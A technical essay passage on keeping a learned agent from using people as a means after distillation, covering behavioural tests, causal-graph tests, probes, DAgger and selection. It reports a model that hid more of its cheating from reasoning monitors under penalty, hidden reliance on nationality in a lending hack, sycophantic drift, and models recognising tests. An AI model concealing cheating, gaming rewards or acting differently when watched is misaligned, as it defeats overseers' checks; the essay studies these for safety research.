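Google reported a related accident in October 2026. A penalty meant to discourage a model from cheating also reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't used in any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the amount of cheating, unmentioned cheating roughly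 quadrupled.

In Google's run the penalty could depend directly on the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that pressure on one output spreads to another that doesn't affect the reward. When Google hid the reasoning from the penalty in a comparable run, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. Drori and colleagues' experiments show that spillover can happen under output-only training, and Google's comparison suggests that it isn't always large. None of these experiments involved a severed causal path. For a cut, the safest assumption is that fine-tuning on an unrelated task may change how the student treats the protected variable, and that developers have to measure the direction and size of any change.

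### How long trained habits last

Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning seems to change how often a model does things more than what it can do. Wu and colleagues compared language models before and after such training on questions with checkable answers, sampling up to thousands of answers per question. Across six comparisons, the trained models still solved 93 to 99% of the questions that the starting models could solve at least once. At most 2% of the questions the trained models solved were ones the starting models had not. But training could greatly change how often a model succeeded. On a hard graph-colouring task, one model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 12% to 96%, although the starting model also solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts.

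If a student that respects a cut still pushes now and then, reinforcement learning on the uncut return can readily amplify those pushes. If it practically never pushes, ordinary fine-tuning may not discover the push. There are exceptions, though, as one trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved within the sampling limit.

The same model could no longer solve 175 questions that its starting model could, and losses outnumbered gains in every comparison. A restraint that matters only in unusual situations could disappear in the same way while average scores improve. The training method makes a difference. Starting from one model and one set of mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, which imitates worked solutions, kept or widened the range of solvable questions on all six of their benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed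 it on four.

Shapira and colleagues studied models' willingness to tell users they are mistaken, a trained disposition that developers would like to keep. In their experiments, rewards learned from human preferences were often higher for agreeing with a false belief than for correcting it, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They also show that the shift is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the starting probability of the unwanted behaviour, so a model that almost always corrects its users changes little unless the reward advantage is very large.

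A trained habit is also more likely to last when the new reward still reinforces it. Miłosz and colleagues' distilled chess network kept its playing strength under further training on game results, probably because rewarding wins reinforced good play. Training a student on the uncut return does not similarly reinforce leaving people alone.

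## Testing for the cut and keeping it

To find out whether a trained network has kept the cut, testers need situations where a network with the cut would choose differently from one that learned a substitute. They can change the protected variable itself or change only how the agent's actions affect it.

### Changing one thing at a time

In the barging task, a network that always goes the long way can be identified by starting the person in the river. A network that takes the short way could be planning either with the cut or without it.

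Changing an action's effect tests the cut more directly. Suppose a fence stops the agent from pushing anyone, but a bell stands beside the path, and every extra step reduces the reward by 0.1. In half of the episodes, the bell is connected and ringing it startles the person into the river. In the other half, it is visibly disconnected and ringing it does nothing. An agent that takes the bell's effect into account rings it only when it is connected. The cut planner never rings it, because in its model the person stays put either way.

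A network that has learned to avoid bells would pass this test too. To catch that, testers can give the agent a permitted reason to ring, such as a reward of 0.5. The cut planner then rings both bells, because it counts the reward and ignores the fall.

| Rule | Rings a disconnected bell | Rings a connected bell | Rings a disconnected bell that pays | Rings a connected bell that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
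| Plan with the path cut | no | no | yes | yes |
| Maximise the uncut return, with or without a ban on pushing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoid anything that moves people | no | no | yes | no |
| Never ring a bell | no | no | no | no |

Each rule gives a different row, so these four episodes distinguish the rules, but they don't rank them by safety. For example, a network that avoids anything that moves people has not kept the cut, yet it leaves the person dry and still collects the harmless payment.

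If the network outputs a probability for every action, testers can directly read the probability of ringing in each situation. With a language model whose actions are long passages of text, they usually have to sample its actions. If the model never rings in 300 episodes, they can be 95% confident that it rings less than 1% of the time in episodes of that kind.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a test of this sort in MONA's lending task by changing only the applicant's nationality. Reading the summaries one at a time might not have revealed that the ordinarily trained models relied on nationality. In one pair of summaries, the applicant earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. Her debt-to-income ratio is described as very low when she is Welsh, but when she is English, her margin is described as extremely low and needing careful consideration. Neither summary mentions that nationality made the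 difference.

The swap shows whether nationality influences the decision. It doesn't test a cut in the action's effects, because a lending model can't change where an applicant comes from. Another of their checks comes closer, because it replaced the model that makes the final decision with a frozen one, which changes what a given summary leads to. Early in ordinary training, the hack needed little coordination between the summary and the decision. Later, a better hack emerged that depended on this coordination.

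### Mechanised causal graphs and frozen networks

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides a formal language for such tests. It uses mechanised causal graphs, which pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism node that specifies how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that the second would change in response to a change in the first.

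Their example is a mouse that stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

If experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse learns this, it will go left. So an arrow runs from the mechanism for the cheese's position to the mouse's decision rule. A second arrow runs to the decision rule from the mechanism for the mouse's position, because a mouse that usually slid the opposite way from the one it chose should aim away from the cheese. The second arrow disappears if finding the cheese stops depending on where the mouse ends up, because position matters to the mouse only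 as a means of finding the cheese.

A cut can be defined in the same way, by changing only how the agent's actions move the person and telling the agent about the change before it chooses a policy. If the agent's decision rule changes, it was using the person's position as a means. This test changes the uncut planner's rule but not the cut planner's.

The difficulty is that the agent must learn about the change first. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. They point out that a thermostat doesn't adapt when someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning are like the thermostat. Training would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the finished network is frozen and can respond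 only to what it observes.

If testers secretly connect a bell, a frozen network's decision whether to ring it stays the same, so even a network with no cut appears to pass. The testers have to make the change visible, through a wire or a written notice, or let a network with memory observe the bell working a few times. They also need a control, such as a similar notice that the long way has flooded. If the network doesn't respond to that notice either, its lack of response to the bell is not evidence of a cut.

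Testers could instead apply the mechanism test to the whole training process by training one network in a world where bells work and another in a world where they don't. A cut planner makes the same choices in both worlds, so networks distilled from it should differ only by chance. If developers then tune the networks on the uncut return, the two will probably diverge. This comparison can identify the training stage that reopened the path, but it doesn't show how either network would respond to an unfamiliar device.

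Mechanised graphs also show a causal path that a cut on single actions misses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes decision theories partly by what they treat the agent as choosing, which is an action in causal decision theory and a decision rule in functional decision theory. Training and selection also act on whole decision rules. Suppose people have learned that a certain model of robot pushes, so they step aside whenever one approaches. By the time a robot chooses its action, they have already moved, so cutting the link from that action to their position changes nothing. But developers who compare whole policies by average return will favour the pushy one because its reputation gets people out of its way. Testers can look for this causal path by changing what people have heard about the robot while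 keeping its actions the same.

### What interpretability could add

Looking inside the network could help distinguish a student that gives no weight to a bell's effects from one that hasn't yet learned what the bell does.

Bush and colleagues showed that editing a Sokoban network's internal plan can control its route. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and the network took the short one by default. They then edited its internal activity to mark the squares on the short path as ones it would never step on and to direct it towards the long path. When they edited the final layer, the network solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. In another 200 levels, their edits made it push a box along the longer route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

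Testers could try something similar with the barging student. They would first make it ring bells and push people in a simulator, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from its internal activity whether it predicts a clear path afterwards. Then they would edit that prediction. If a student that predicts a blocked path starts ringing the bell when that prediction is changed to a clear path, it gives credit for clearing the path. If it predicts that the bell will clear the path but its choice doesn't depend on that prediction, this is good evidence of a cut. If the probe finds no such prediction, the student may just not have learned how its actions affect the path.

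This would be harder than in Sokoban, where Bush and colleagues guessed in advance which concepts the network used, and where the network's architecture keeps an internal map that lines up with the board. They leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment learns to plan. A probe can also miss an expectation that the network stores in a form the probe can't read, so a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful edit.

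### When the student recognises the test

Behavioural evidence also weakens if the student can tell when someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best.

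This measures what a model can do when asked, which may differ from what it does unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it examined distinguishes tests from deployment. But across 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links between detecting a test, behaving differently in it and being easy to control. Developers also can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in deployment, and warns that a model that doesn't mention it may still be aware.

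Suppose a student would ring the bell in a fraction *q* of real episodes, but recognises 90% of tests and never rings in those. Testers then see it ring in only 0.1*q* of their episodes. If they see no ringing in 300 episodes, they can put the rate in tests below 1%, but *q* could still be as high as 10%. Comparing connected and disconnected bells doesn't help, because the student rings neither when it recognises a test. Testers could instead build episodes from real records, or check the results against behaviour after deployment. A small network trained only on a grid has no concept of a test, which is a good reason to run the first experiments on one.

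### A direct experiment

The experiment needs a larger version of the barging task. Each episode has a path, a river, a person, a long way round and a device that may move people. The agent can see whether the device is connected. The payoffs remain 10 and 1, with a penalty of 0.1 for each extra step.

The experimenters compare three agents: a cut planner that overwrites the person's position at every step, a student trained to copy that planner's choices, and a policy with the student's architecture trained by trial and error on the path-specific reward. They also train a control network on the uncut return from the start. The control is necessary because, as Krueger and colleagues explain, a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it has too little capacity or training, or by chance. Krueger and colleagues kept their test problems extremely simple for this reason. Unless the control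 network reliably pushes people and rings connected bells, restraint in the other networks is weak evidence that the cut caused it.

In training, the person is sometimes on the path and sometimes already in the river. Half of the devices are connected, and some give a small bonus. The experimenters train with 0, 1, 3, 10 or 30 kinds of device, using 20 random seeds for each number. They keep ten more kinds for testing, and run three sets of tests.

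- **New states** use familiar devices in new layouts, including some where the long way is blocked.
- **New routes** use the ten unfamiliar devices, both connected and disconnected, with and without a bonus.
- **Changed mechanisms** give a familiar action a new and visible effect on people, such as a slippery bank that makes them step back into the water. Other episodes change something the agent may use, to check that it notices.

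For the devices, the main measure is

$$D = P(\text{uses it} \mid \text{connected}) - P(\text{uses it} \mid \text{disconnected}).$$

When the device gives no bonus and is the only way to clear the path, *D* is 0 for the cut planner and 1 for the uncut planner. When it gives a bonus, *D* is 0 for both planners and −1 for a network that avoids moving people. A network that never uses devices has a *D* of 0, so the experimenters also have to report how often each network uses them.

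They then tune copies of both networks on the uncut return, in episodes where pushing is the only way to move the person, and repeat every test. The tuning should use several strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting network. Other copies train on errands with no people in them, to measure the effect of unrelated training.

If the student's *D* stays near 0 on unfamiliar devices that bring no benefit, and the student still uses the ones that do, it has learned something that works like the cut. If *D* is near 0 for familiar devices but near 1 for unfamiliar ones, it has learned a list of prohibitions. Varying the number of kinds of device in training would show how many the student needs to learn the cut instead of the list, or whether 30 are too few.

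If the policy trained on the reward does better, that would suggest that a policy learns more from trying a push and getting no credit for it than from copying a planner that never pushes. A better result for the student would suggest that trial and error left old habits in place, because the path-specific reward doesn't directly penalize a push.

Tuning could reverse the earlier results. A network with a list of prohibitions might start pushing but still leave bells alone, because tuning removed only one item from the list. A network that represents the cut as a single step in its planning might lose it for every device at once. If so, the student that best generalized the cut to new situations would also be the easiest to spoil. If both networks keep *D* near 0 even when the tuned control pushes freely, that would be strong evidence that the cut can survive tuning as well as distillation.

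### Having the planner label the student's own states

The best-studied remedy for the situations a student reaches through its own mistakes is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the method. Engineers first train a student on the planner's runs. They let the student act, run the planner from every state the student reached, add the planner's choices to the old data and train again. They then repeat the process with the new student.

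Let *J* be the total cost of a run of *T* steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step. Ordinary cloning can add up to $T^2\varepsilon$ to the planner's cost. After enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of the students satisfies

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{planner}) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could have achieved on the states from all *N* rounds. The number *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the planner takes over straight afterwards, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with *T*.

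With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the main term is only 0.2 if the planner can recover from any mistake at a cost of 2, compared with 10 for cloning. The guarantee is weakest for harm that nobody can undo. If the cost counts every step that a person spends in the river, and nobody can get out, one push near the start can add almost 100 to the cost, which brings the main term back to about 10.

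Ross and colleagues distilled a planner that played Super Mario Bros. with full access to the game's internal state into a student that saw only features of the screen. A cloned student often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and the records of its play never showed how to get free. More records of the same kind didn't help. With DAgger, the student got stuck, received the planner's advice and learned to escape. After 20 rounds it travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250. In a racing game with a human teacher, the student trained with DAgger never fell off the track after 15 rounds, while cloning didn't improve with more laps.

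*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the result as a policy that matches the expert across the full range of states it encounters. A cut may not carry over to states outside that range. If no training episode contains a bell, the student never reaches a state with one, so the planner never labels such a state.

The engineers also have to run the planner on every new state and let an unreliable student act, which they should do only in a simulator. A less obvious drawback is that after an accidental push, the cut planner labels the next state "take the short way", which gives later tuning on the uncut return more to reinforce.

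### Training where the planners disagree

Engineers can also run a cut planner and an uncut planner on many generated episodes and train the student heavily on those where the two choose differently. If such episodes make up half of the training data, a student that always gets them wrong is wrong half of the time, which produces a strong training signal to correct it.

The best evidence comes from work on goal misgeneralisation, where agents pursued a proxy until it differed from the true goal in enough training levels. Nobody in that work distilled a planner with a severed causal path, so we don't know what share of episodes would need a similar separation to preserve the cut.

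A student trained only on disagreements may learn to avoid every device, because the right answer in all of them is to forgo an advantage. The training set should therefore also include disconnected devices and devices worth using, so that the student learns when the cut planner does use them.

This takes more work than two planning runs per episode. The engineers need an accurate model of how the agent could exploit people, because the uncut planner can't find a route that isn't in its model. They also have to build and run that planner, and keep its choices out of the student's training targets.

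### Keeping the planner in use

If the planner runs at deployment, the cut remains in software that engineers can inspect and correct, so they don't have to rely on the student having learned it. The network can suggest actions to speed up the search, but the planner chooses the action. Engineers can also handle a new kind of bell by updating the planner's model, which is quicker than retraining a network.

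The disadvantage is that the planner is slow, which is why engineers distilled it in the first place. Suppose the network takes a hundredth of a second per decision and the planner takes a full second. Checking every decision makes the system about a hundred times slower. Checking only the 5% of decisions that seem likely to affect people brings the average down to 0.06 seconds, but the system then needs a way to pick out that 5%, and it may miss decisions that involve an unfamiliar device.

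A deployed planner may also have less information than it did in training. The planner used to train the Mario student could read the game's memory and simulate the consequences of each action exactly. A planner on a real riverbank must rely on cameras and a learned model. It keeps the cut only if it recognises the person and the network's value estimates don't bring the removed path back into the search.

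### Distilling again after each update

When developers can't keep the planner running, they can distill again after every update, as expert iteration does, using states that the updated network reaches. They have to finish this distillation before releasing the network.

If developers distill into the updated network, it may keep its new skill at using people even after its behaviour is corrected. Distilling into an untrained network avoids most of this problem, as the unlearning experiments with Korean suggest, but requires a complete training run. The new network also won't learn what the update taught unless the planner has learned it too. For changes such as new prices or a new map, developers can add the update to the planner's model before distilling. This is much harder if the update taught the network to write in a better style or recognise new objects, because the planner may have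 no way to represent that knowledge.

No experiment has yet measured how well repeated distillation preserves a cut. In each round, the new student may again learn a substitute rule.

### Cutting the path in later training and selection

The remaining remedy is to stop rewarding the removed path after distillation. Developers use the path-specific reward for all further training and a path-specific score whenever they choose between networks.

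Farquhar and colleagues did this in the selection step of their recommender simulation, which slightly increased training time. Of their three baselines, the one that simulated users' tastes under random recommendations performed marginally better than the others. Holding tastes at their starting values did nearly as well, so the method may not need a very detailed forecast. But that result comes from a simulation in which the researchers could read every user's tastes directly.

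The score is much harder to compute with real users. A company could instead compare two recommenders on each new user's first choice, before either system has had time to change that user. This avoids most of the problem but ignores legitimate long-term benefits, such as loyalty earned through good service.

Developers who can't apply the cut everywhere should start with the selection steps that have the most control over the network. Population-based training copies whole sets of weights many times in a run, so it can pick out and spread a network that exploits the path. A search that only adjusts the learning rate between runs has less influence. Developers choose the final version to release only once, but that choice also selects a complete set of weights, and they often base it on results from live users.
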